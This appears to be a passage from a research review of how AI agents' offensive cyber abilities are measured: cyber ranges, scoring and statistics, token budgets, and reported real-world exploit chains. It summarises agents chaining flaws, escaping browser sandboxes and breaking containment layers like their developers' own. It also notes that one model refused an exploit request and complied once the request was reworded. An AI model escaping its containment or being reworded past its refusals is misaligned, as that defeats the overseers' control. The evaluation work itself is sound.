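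These limits mostly make the network easier than a well-run real one, but some features of the test held the agents back. AISI says that a better agent program, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent might all improve the results. It also didn't measure how much the models could help a skilled human attacker. For these reasons, AISI describes the result as a lower bound on the models' ability.

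### Planted and unplanted paths as evidence

An agent that completes The Last Ones has to find the route without being told it, but the designers chose where to put each password or weakness so that they would fit together. An agent that has read many accounts of security exercises may recognise the pattern. A planted path therefore tests whether an agent can reconstruct a combination that a person has already made, which is probably easier than noticing one that nobody designed.

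In Zero Energy, the designers tried to leave no route, and other specialists reviewed their work. These people had missed, underestimated or accidentally introduced whatever the Astra models used. The agents might still have guessed that a test was likely to have a solution, but nobody had arranged the network to lead them to it. The result is therefore better evidence that the agents found the route themselves, even if the router error helped.

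A test on a network without a planted path gives weaker evidence about what the agents found. AISI had a list of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, so it could report that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16. Without a planted path, reviewers have to work out the route from the logs after the runs, and nobody can rate its flaws beforehand.

The completion rate also doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successful runs relied on the same weakness or took different routes. If they all depended on one weakness, the result would show that the agent exploits it reliably, and one repair might be enough to stop the agent. If the runs took different routes, the agent would have shown more ability to find combinations, and a defender would have much more to fix.

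The Astra models' success also made failures on Zero Energy easier to interpret. It proved that at least one route existed from their starting position, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are evidence of Sol's limits, at least with the time and tokens it had. An evaluator who builds a network without a planted path may therefore learn little from agents' failures until one agent succeeds.

AgentCyberRange falls between the two kinds of test. Its designers planted the paths, but most machines in its networks are decoys, and one path ends with a flaw that the agent has to discover by reading source code. The designers knew about this flaw, but an agent that completed the path would have found it without a published description. Liu, Dai and colleagues also published their networks so that others could repeat the tests, which makes contamination a growing risk here too.

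An evaluator can also turn a successful run on a network with no planted flaws into a more controlled test. The evaluator first reconstructs the agent's route and has an analyst who hasn't seen the run rate each flaw. The evaluator then repairs one flaw at a time and reruns the agent to see whether each repair stops it or it finds another route.

AISI's next version of Zero Energy should answer part of this question by testing agents that start outside the network and, separately, agents that start from an intentional foothold. If the Astra models still reach the research systems from outside after AISI has corrected the router, they didn't need the router error. If they succeed only from the foothold, the error gave them access they would otherwise have had to break in to get.

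## Scoring a multi-step run

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both reached the goal of Zero Energy in every completed run, but the median cost was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An evaluator can score a long run in several reasonable ways, and the choice can change which agent ranks higher.

### Five measures

The simplest measure is end-to-end completion, the share of runs in which the agent reaches the final goal. Average steps completed also counts progress in runs that fell short. With partial credit, the evaluator awards marks at chosen checkpoints. Expert time is how long a skilled person would need for the same work. Irregular proposed a fifth measure, cost per success. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* defines it as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes.

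Suppose two agents each attempt a 32-step network ten times. Agent A completes four attempts and gets stuck after step 6 in the other six. Agent B completes one attempt and gets stuck after step 24 in the other nine. Each attempt costs $200 for A and $40 for B. The evaluator gives a fifth of the marks at each of steps 6, 12, 18, 24 and 32. An expert would need 1 hour for the first 6 steps, 5 hours for the first 24 and 20 hours for all 32.

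| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end completion | 40% | 10% | A |
| Average steps completed | 16.4 | 24.8 | B |
| Partial credit | 0.52 | 0.82 | B |
| Cost per success | $500 | $400 | B |
| Average expert time of the work done | 8.6 hours | 6.5 hours | A |

A defender who fears losing the whole network should worry more about A. An attacker with little money might prefer B. Someone trying to guess which agent's successor will finish reliably would want to know why B keeps stopping at step 24.

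Real results include a possible reversal of this kind. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert capture-the-flag tasks but completed The Last Ones slightly less often in the first results reported by Digital Watch and The Decoder. In AISI's later figures, the two models tied on the range, and neither of the earlier gaps was large enough to trust.

An average success rate can also obscure how many scenarios an agent is able to solve. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, but Irregular reports that it solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once.

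Cost per success includes the money spent on failed runs, so it can be higher than the cost of a successful run. GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 is a median over twelve runs, all of which succeeded. If each run had cost $168 but only three in ten had succeeded, each success would have cost $560.

### Credit for unfinished runs

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Most benchmarks that test agents on this work give no credit for partial progress. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) found partial-credit scoring in only 4 of 19 benchmarks. Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't distinguish failing at the first step of reconnaissance from failing at the last step of exploitation, a distinction Peng and colleagues consider fundamental.

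*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) turns the public solution of each capture-the-flag task in its benchmark, DeepRed, into a list of checkpoints, such as identifying a service or recovering a password, and scores an agent by the number it passes. This works well because each task has a single solution path. In a network with several routes, an agent that found a shortcut would lose marks for skipping unnecessary steps.

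A more forgiving rule is to credit the state an agent reaches. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) accepts any tool or command that produces the same state as the reference solution. This still requires a list of states to look for, and some targets don't have an obvious one. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) uses checklists for two practice machines with clear attack chains, but not for a third that has several independent weaknesses and no intended chain. The agents got into that machine under every condition tested, so the researchers compared their efficiency instead. Zero Energy poses the same difficulty.

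Partial credit also depends on how the designers divide the attack into steps. If they split one login into three steps, every agent that gets past it is credited with two extra steps. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps out of 32 on The Last Ones therefore doesn't mean it did 69% of the work.

### The arithmetic of a 32-step chain

If an agent succeeds at each step independently with probability p, it completes all 32 steps with probability p³². The average number of steps it completes before its first failure is p + p² + … + p³².

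| Reliability per step | Runs completed | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |
| 95%, with one retry per step | 92% | 30.7 |

For the last row to hold, the agent must notice each failure and have the same 95% chance of success when it retries. It then fails a step only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so its reliability per step is 99.75%. On these assumptions, allowing one retry per step improves completion more than raising reliability from 95% to 99% does.

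We can check this model against results from The Last Ones. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps corresponds to a reliability of about 97.6% per step, which predicts that it would complete 46% of its runs. It completed 30%. Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to about 95.3% and predicts 22%, but it completed none of its ten runs. This could be bad luck, since an agent with a 22% chance of finishing each run would fail all ten about 8% of the time. Still, both agents finished less often than predicted, as we would expect if some steps are much harder than others.

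### Why the steps are not independent

Differences in difficulty between steps can alone make an estimate based on average reliability badly wrong. If an agent has a 99% chance of success at each of 31 steps and a 30% chance at one other, it completes 22% of its runs. Applying its average reliability of just under 97% to every step would predict 36%.

Runs also differ. An agent may understand the network early in one run and follow a false lead for hours in the next. Suppose its chance of completing each step is 99% in half of its runs and 91% in the rest. The average is 95%, but the agent completes about 39% of its runs, twice the figure in the table for 95%.

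The assumption about retries is the least realistic. An agent that fails because it doesn't know a technique will probably fail again when it retries. If retries succeed on only half of the failed steps, reliability per step rises to 97.5% and completion to 44%, not 92%. A failed attempt can also make another impossible, as when agents in SandboxEscapeBench crashed the machine they were attacking.

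A failed step doesn't always end a run. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) divides an attack into eleven milestones. Some must be reached in order, while others lie on parallel paths. If an agent can take another path when one is blocked, multiplying the success probabilities of the steps along a single path underestimates the agent's overall chance of success.

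Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra show how hard it is to predict performance on a long run from separate tasks. The model succeeded every time on Irregular's isolated tasks that involved network attacks or finding and exploiting flaws, yet it averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench. Failures on steps like those can't explain the gap. But the model scored only 52% on isolated tasks that involved evading detection, so scenarios that require stealth could account for much of the gap, even if the model connects steps perfectly.

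Researchers who study long tasks also disagree about whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long the work would take a human. If so, its success rate has a half-life, and an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord called the evidence merely suggestive, and in 2026 concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

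*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that the data can't show that the risk of failure falls during a run, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Even if the risk is constant within every task, averaging easy tasks with hard ones makes it appear to fall, since most successes at long lengths come from easy tasks. If the risk does fall, an agent that gets through the early steps of a chain has a better chance at the later ones than multiplying per-step success rates suggests. To find out whether it falls, an evaluator would have to run the same long task many times and record where each run fails.

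### How much ten runs can show

Evaluators rarely run a cyber range more than about a dozen times per model, so they should report an interval of plausible completion rates. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments. The usual textbook formula works poorly with so few runs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that its interval shrinks to nothing as the observed rate approaches 0% or 100%, so twelve successes in twelve runs would seem to show that an agent never fails. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval instead. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the Wilson interval was also among the best for small pass-or-fail samples.

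For an observed rate p̂ in n runs, the limits of the 95% Wilson interval are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

| Model and range | Completions | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
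| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The intervals for 3 and 6 completions overlap heavily. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and completed nine of the twenty runs between them, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

Twelve perfect runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds on Zero Energy, but its failure rate could still be nearly one in four. AISI would need 73 successes in a row to raise the lower limit on its success rate to 95%.

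The interval also depends on which runs the evaluator counts. AISI was right to leave out GPT-6 Astra's interrupted twelfth run, because the model didn't cause the fault, but counting it as a failure would lower the bottom of the interval from 74% to 65%. Evaluators should decide how to treat faults, refusals and crashes before the runs, because afterwards they might be tempted to choose the rule that gives the result they expected.

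None of these intervals accounts for differences between networks. Running an agent twelve times on Zero Energy gives a fairly good estimate of how often it completes Zero Energy. To estimate how often it would take over hardened networks in general, an evaluator would need to test it on many of them.

### Token budgets

A completion rate means little unless the evaluator also gives the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model tested completed the range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, every model would have had a completion rate of zero, including those that completed the range with more tokens.

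In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that recent models they tested could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical evaluations allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks became solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These runs cost around $10 each on average and less than $60 at most, but the total grows quickly when an evaluator repeats many tasks several times.

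AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Its illustrative example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If every attempt used its whole budget, the average number of tokens per success would rise from 40 million to 167 million, so the agent would score six times better on completion rate but about four times worse on tokens per success.

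The number of tokens used per success is also high when the budget is too small, because almost no attempt has time to succeed. As the budget rises, this number falls to a minimum and then climbs again, because a growing share of the extra tokens goes to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. An evaluator can use that minimum to estimate the fewest tokens needed per success, but has to set the budget well above that point to find out what the agent can do at all.

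Plotting success against tokens used is a better way to report results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) does this for AISI's cyber tests. A run that succeeds after 35 million tokens counts as a failure at every smaller budget and a success from there on, so one long run provides results for many budgets. This assumes the agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit.

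All ten models tested on 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had reached the limit of its ability, and the newer version of Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the steps. These two results are slightly at odds with AISI's statement a month earlier that performance on its ranges would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

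McFadyen and colleagues also separate three kinds of improvement that a single score combines. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two of its five runs, reliability is how often it solves those tasks, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs. Newer models improved on all three in the capture-the-flag tasks. A model that starts solving harder tasks will use more tokens on them, so it can seem less efficient than one that solves only easy tasks. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on tasks that every model could solve, and found a similar gain in efficiency.

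Two models' scores are comparable only if both had the same budget and the same limits on turns and time. Feedback also matters, because an agent that isn't told when it has succeeded might stop too early or keep working after it has finished. In AISI's cyber runs, the testing software told the model when it had completed the task but gave no sign of partial progress.

### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a set success rate. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, record how often the model succeeds, fit a curve of success against task length and find the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A model with a two-hour horizon might take only minutes to finish a task that takes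 a person two hours.

The time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. METR's 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons. They would be only about three times shorter if the risk of failure were constant, as Ord originally suggested.

Peters (2025) applied the method to cybersecurity and found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and that this horizon was doubling roughly every five months. The study was a hobby project that gave each model one attempt per task and at most 25 tool uses in the capture-the-flag tasks. Peters estimated most of the human times with AI help and took most of the rest from the fastest team in each competition. The fastest team's times are shorter than a typical expert's, which lowers the horizon.

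In May 2026, AISI published its own estimate, made that February, that the 80% horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

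AISI warned that limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps models comparable over time, understates what they can do. In its later work, raising the limit to 50 million increased the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so the apparent speed of progress depends on the limit too. The 14-hour figure deserves extra caution because it is longer than any task in the suite and is therefore an extrapolation beyond the data.

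The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. The choice of models matters less, since leaving out any one of them gives an estimated doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months.

AISI estimated these horizons from isolated tasks and left out its cyber ranges because it had only two at the time. A model with a 14-hour horizon has therefore not shown that it can complete a 14-hour attack across several machines.

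### SOLVE+

Comparing ranges requires a measure of how hard each one is. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes an early system for scoring the difficulty of a whole scenario. The designers assign the score before they test any model, so it reflects the scenario rather than the agent's performance.

SOLVE+ covers six capabilities: finding flaws, developing exploits, gathering information, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning and coordinating the operation. The designers divide the scenario into steps and rate each step on the first five, using tables that describe what each score means. They rate planning and coordination once for the whole scenario.

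Each step's score is ln(Σe^cᵢ − (n − 1)), where the cᵢ are the capability scores and n is 5. The highest capability score largely determines the result, and the others add a little. For example, a step with 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for staying hidden scores 3.2. The same formula then combines the step scores, with n as the number of steps, and the designers add one fifth of the planning score. Scores below 4 count as easy, below 7 as medium, below 9 as hard, and from 9 to 10 as expert, the same ranges that CVSS uses for severity.

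Irregular's worked example is a ten-step exercise from MITRE, based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group widely linked to Russian intelligence. The hardest step scores 3.4, so every step is easy on its own. The planning score of 4.2 adds 0.84, and the whole scenario scores 5.4, which counts as medium.

A score for chains should rise as steps are added, and the SOLVE+ score does. Three steps scored 3.0 each combine to about 4.1 before planning is counted, and 32 of them combine to 6.4. Under FIRST's rule for combined severity scores, adding steps does not raise the score in this way. But SOLVE+ measures difficulty, so an evaluator interested in minor flaws would also need severity ratings.

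Two scenarios with the same total score may be hard for different reasons, so Irregular publishes the profile of steps beside the total. With that profile, an evaluator can see whether an agent stopped at a step that needed an exploit or at one that needed a careful search for passwords. The scoring system is still at version 0.5, and the one-fifth weight for planning is Irregular's current best estimate.

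A bigger problem is that SOLVE+ rates how hard a task is for people, and different things are hard for models. FrontierCyber, another of Irregular's test suites, groups its challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones.

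## Chains found in real software and live systems

AISI's ranges and Irregular's scenarios were built only to be attacked. Several organisations have also tested agents on software and systems that people use, working on their own code or on laboratory copies. As with Zero Energy, nobody planted a path for the agent to find. However, most published accounts come from the organisations that ran the tests. They leave out technical details to protect users and rarely include the agent's failure rate.

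### AISI's cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI staff used several advanced models to attack a staging copy of the institute's own research platform. Engineers use this copy to test changes before making them on the real platform. The staff were looking for misconfigurations, which are settings that allow more access than intended. The copy contained no real data, but its flaws also existed in the real platform.

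The simulated attacker started with the ordinary access a researcher has on a development machine. The goals were to gain extra privileges, reach other researchers' data or steal login credentials. AISI tried three methods:

- A coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible flaws.
- An autonomous agent worked inside the staging copy and tried to reach information that an ordinary researcher shouldn't be able to read.
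- A security researcher worked with a model, approved each of its actions and followed up the best leads by hand.

Reading source code produced the most warnings of high or critical flaws. It also unexpectedly took the most staff time, because only experienced engineers could tell which warnings mattered. Many described flaws that were less serious than the model had rated them, or that nobody could exploit in practice. The engineers had deliberately accepted some of the weaknesses and had already blocked others elsewhere in the code.

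The other two methods both found the same hole in the platform's isolation. An attack in five independent steps gave an ordinary user access to other users' running work and data without the victims having to do anything. One model found the attack for less than £150 in tokens, and even the whole project cost less than £1,000 in tokens.

AISI's engineers could follow the path but found it unintuitive, and they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the misconfiguration and other problems the models found, including faulty access controls and weaknesses in the software supply chain.

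This is the closest published case to the three-flaw example, since the agent read data that its account should never have reached. It's less clear whether the agent chained minor flaws. AISI describes one misconfiguration that took five steps to exploit, but also reports that the most capable models chained several flaws to reach unauthorised data. It doesn't say how many of the five steps needed a separate flaw, and it hasn't published severity ratings for the steps. It does describe some of the flaws the models found as critical.

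Every model found something worth fixing, and different models suited different methods, but AISI doesn't name the models or give them scores. It also doesn't report how many runs missed the five-step path, or whether every model had the chance to look for it. AISI expects that the models might have found more with larger token budgets.

A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced one would have given AISI's defenders some warning. It detected repeated attempts to take on other identities and some unexpected network traffic. AISI doesn't say whether those alerts would have come early enough to stop the attack.

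The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a larger exercise on public code from nine government organisations. Over a month, teams found 407 flaws for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. One team added a stage in which agents combined individual findings into possible attack paths, then another to check whether the findings were valid. The centre doesn't report how many of those paths were real.

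It does conclude that the choice of model matters less than how people use it, because many recent models are about equally good at scanning code. That may be true of finding flaws but not of combining them.

### Low-severity flaws at Cloudflare

The internet services company Cloudflare saw a much larger difference between models in combining flaws. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company used Mythos Preview and other models on more than fifty of its own code repositories. The other models found many of the same flaws and explained well why they mattered, but did not connect them. Mythos Preview could take low-severity flaws that would normally sit unnoticed on a to-do list and combine them into one more severe exploit.

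This is the most direct public statement that an agent has combined minor flaws. It comes from the owner of the code, who is well placed to know which flaws its staff would have ignored. It also agrees with the web exercise by Peng and colleagues, in which a stronger model was much better at using flaws that weaker models had already found.

Cloudflare gives no example of such a chain, no count and no ratings. In its general illustration of chaining, an attacker exploits one serious flaw, a memory error, in several stages to gain full control of a system. Cloudflare may also have seen real combinations of minor flaws, but the illustration suggests that it uses "chain" for both kinds of attack.

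The result also depends on the system around the model and on how requests are worded. Cloudflare's staff built an eight-stage system that typically ran about fifty agents at once, each searching for one kind of flaw in one area. Other agents tried to disprove what they found. Mythos Preview sometimes refused to write a demonstration exploit, then agreed when someone worded the request differently. Some chains may therefore be missing because the model declined to build them.

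### Four flaws in a browser

Browser makers expect to miss some flaws, so they design browsers to withstand one. A browser runs each website's code in a sandbox. An attacker who takes over the code inside it normally needs a second flaw to get out, and perhaps a third to take control of the operating system. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that even one flaw rated high or critical usually isn't enough to compromise Firefox.

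The flaws in a browser chain can all be serious. In one release of Firefox, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. These ratings don't follow CVSS. Mozilla rates a flaw high if normal browsing could trigger it. It judges by the kind of error the flaw causes, and usually doesn't check whether anyone can build an exploit.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Anthropic's model had written a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Earlier that year, Anthropic had written that Claude wasn't yet producing exploits that combined several flaws to escape a browser's sandbox.

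Gupta calls the four flaws "low-severity bugs" in *AI Vulnerability Chaining*. Carlini and colleagues give no severity rating for any of the four, so their account provides no basis for calling the flaws minor.

A flaw can be of little use alone and still get a high rating. Carlini and colleagues point out that a single flaw often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading or changing protected memory, which isn't very useful alone when all the defences are on. Mozilla, for example, would still normally rate a memory error as high if an ordinary web page could trigger it.

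The agent also had help with at least part of this work. For several browsers, Mythos Preview found the first flaws and combined them into a working exploit by itself. Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to make the exploits more severe. In one case, they joined the browser exploit to a sandbox escape and a third exploit against the operating system, so that a visit to a web page was enough to let an attacker modify the kernel. This is probably the four-flaw chain, although the researchers don't say so. The most important missing detail is whether they or the model thought of joining the exploits.

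Outsiders can't check the chain either, because the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic announced it. The researchers published hashes, which are short codes calculated from the exploit files. Once Anthropic releases the files, anyone can use the hashes to confirm that they existed in April. The researchers admit that a hash doesn't prove anything about what a file contains.

### Chains in operating systems

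Anthropic's results on the Linux kernel are better evidence that a model can combine flaws. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen examples in which Mythos Preview chained two, three or sometimes four flaws to give an ordinary user full control of a machine. They say the model found and connected these flaws independently.

One flaw wasn't enough because Linux places its data at unpredictable memory addresses, so an attacker who can change memory doesn't know what they are changing. A second flaw that reveals the addresses solves this problem. Repairing either flaw would stop such an exploit, as in the three-flaw example.

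Some of these flaws may have been minor. An analyst could defend a low rating for a flaw that only reveals a memory address, but it is much harder to call a flaw minor if it lets an ordinary user change the kernel's memory. If the Linux chains typically include a flaw of the second kind, most of them are mixed, like the worked example in FIRST's guide, where one of the two flaws is serious. Carlini and colleagues don't give the severity ratings needed to check this.

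Their best example of errors that are harmless separately, though they don't call it a chain, comes from OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview found a missing check that had gone unnoticed for 27 years because it normally made no difference. It then found a second error that could crash the machine, but only under a condition that seemed impossible. The missing check made that condition possible, so together the errors let a stranger crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary network connections.

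Carlini and colleagues count this as one vulnerability, which is reasonable because neither error was harmful alone. An evaluator who counts only separately rated flaws would miss it, although noticing that two harmless errors can do harm together seems very close to the skill being tested.

### GPT-6 Astra's browser and operating-system exploits

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that limited human help. The company's security experts monitored the model for safety and checked its results, but weren't allowed to give it ideas or influence its direction. Astra received a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the software, common research tools and web access. It could also direct up to 64 helper agents.

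In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and built a chain that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host machine when the browser opened a file. It first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that the browser they had tested lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. As far as OpenAI reports, they didn't tell Astra how to do this, so its chain is stronger evidence of independent work than the four-flaw chain from Mythos Preview.

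The operating-system result is less clearly a chain. Within 12 hours, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and went from an ordinary user's rights to full control. In its announcement on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that the model had combined multiple flaws to do this. In the more detailed system card two days later, OpenAI wrote that Astra found multiple flaws and used one of them to finish the exploit. That flaw may have supplied only the last step, or it may have been enough on its own, in which case the exploit wasn't a chain.

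OpenAI does not name the products or give severity ratings for the flaws in either test. It says it ran "several" such tests on targets "including" a browser and an operating system, but describes only these two, so it is unclear whether Astra did as well in the others.

Irregular's tests of the same model included more failures. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's results, but the two companies may define "hardened" differently, and Irregular's agents had no access to the public internet. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also describes one success that didn't need a chain, in which the model used a single memory flaw in a popular database program to run code with the same rights as the database server.

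OpenAI also tested Astra on individual layers of containment like those it uses internally. The 22 challenges involved programs that run an agent's code, read files or filter outgoing network traffic, and all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. Astra solved 10 of the challenges and Sol solved 1. Breaking one of these layers doesn't free an agent, because OpenAI puts further barriers around them. The results show which steps of an escape an agent might be able to carry out, but not whether it could combine them.

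### What selected successes can prove

One working chain proves that the route existed and that an agent could find it with the help it had. AISI needed only one success to know that its platform had a hole. To estimate how often agents succeed, we also need to know how many times they tried, and that number isn't available for any of the main cases.

| Case | Who chose the target | Human help | Failed attempts | Severity of each flaw |
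|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: cloud platform | AISI, which owns it | Built the automated test; guided the model in another method | Not reported | Not published |
| Cloudflare: own code | Cloudflare, which owns it | Designed the search system | Not reported | Described as low, without ratings |
| Carlini and colleagues: browser | Anthropic | Helped extend the exploit | Not reported | Not published |
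| OpenAI: browser | OpenAI | Asked for a version that worked on the official release | Not reported | Not published |
| OpenAI: operating system | OpenAI | None reported | Not reported | Not published |

If an agent has a 1% chance of completing a chain in each run, it has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 300 runs. After one success, its developer can truthfully announce that the agent built a working chain. Another developer, whose agent succeeds nine times out of ten, might make the same announcement after a single run, so readers couldn't tell from the announcements which agent is more reliable.

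The choice of target adds to the problem. A company that knows its model is good at finding memory errors will naturally test it on software likely to contain them. Even if it reported every attempt, the success rate would apply to that kind of software and not to company networks or cloud platforms.

In Anthropic's work on Linux, Mythos Preview's success rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. The model scanned the kernel several thousand times, and the researchers report nearly a dozen chains. If each scan counts as an attempt, the success rate was below 1%. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in the same kernel and let it choose the 40 that looked most promising. It then built working exploits for more than half of those, adding other flaws where it needed them.

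The researchers published details of the two exploits that they thought best demonstrated the model's abilities. One required more than one flaw and cost less than $2,000. Both need a permission that most well-protected machines don't give to ordinary users.

The cost of a single successful run can be misleading in the same way. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. The full search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings. AISI's £150 figure needs similar caution, although the total cost in that case was also small.

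A later Anthropic study, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), reports its failures properly. It gave models the security updates for 21 flaws in the Windows kernel and three attempts at each flaw. Mythos Preview could crash the system through 18 of them and gained full control through 8, and those 8 exploits cost $15,700 in total. If the 21 flaws are treated as a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval for its rate of gaining full control is 21% to 59%.

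Opus 4.8 did not gain full control through any of the 21 flaws. In several attempts, it could read memory, change memory and find the addresses it needed, but it never combined these abilities. Cloudflare noticed the same weakness in other models. However, Xiao and colleagues required each exploit to start from one assigned flaw, so their "full chains" are mostly evidence about exploiting a single flaw in several stages.

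Reports of failed attempts are useful even without counts, because a list of successful chains alone would make defences look less useful than they are. In its logs, Mozilla found many attempts to escape Firefox's sandbox by a route that human researchers had used before. Its engineers had already changed the browser's design to block that route, and the attempts failed. The Linux kernel's layered defences also kept Mythos Preview from exploiting any of the kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely.

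Selection can also make agents look weaker than they are. By April, maintainers had fully patched less than 1% of the flaws that Anthropic's researchers had found, and the researchers wrote that the exploits they could discuss were the simplest. The most impressive chains may be among those they can't yet describe. Anthropic's public disclosure dashboard (2026) lists 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers by 2 November, of which 629 had a patch.

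Anthropic may already have the missing severity ratings for some of its chains. The dashboard shows that Claude, an outside security firm and the software's maintainer can each rate a flaw, and that Anthropic records their ratings separately. By April, outside experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of them. Once the flaws in a chain have patches, Anthropic could publish each one's rating alongside the exploit that combined them.

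## Monitoring the agent and containing the test

An evaluator has reason to watch an agent during a test both for realism and for safety. To make the test realistic, simulated defenders, who can be people or software, play the part of a company's security team, so an agent can fail by attracting attention. The evaluator's own monitoring is for safety, and should catch an agent that starts acting against anything other than its assigned targets.

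A simulated defender should see only what a real security team would see, such as alerts and network traffic. The evaluator should see everything available, including the agent's instructions and written reasoning, and should be able to stop the run immediately. An evaluator who relies on the simulated defenders for safety may not find out if the agent leaves the simulated network, because the defenders watch only that network.

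### Defenders inside the test

AISI recognised early that capture-the-flag tasks lack defenders. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists poor representation of defensive monitoring among the tasks' limits and describes how AISI adds defensive tools to its ranges. These tools can block or record an action, but an active defender also decides how to respond, for example by disconnecting a machine or cancelling a stolen password, and the agent then has to adapt.

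Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, argue that tests now need active defenders. In an earlier RAND study, even technical users with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 found the harder capture-the-flag tasks very difficult. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave that study's tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a program hung.

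Sperisen and colleagues conclude that passive, vulnerable targets will soon be too easy to measure what the best agents can do. They also point out that AI may be helping defenders, which a test with only an attacker can't show. If an agent takes over an unwatched network, we learn how far attack has advanced, but defence may have advanced as quickly.

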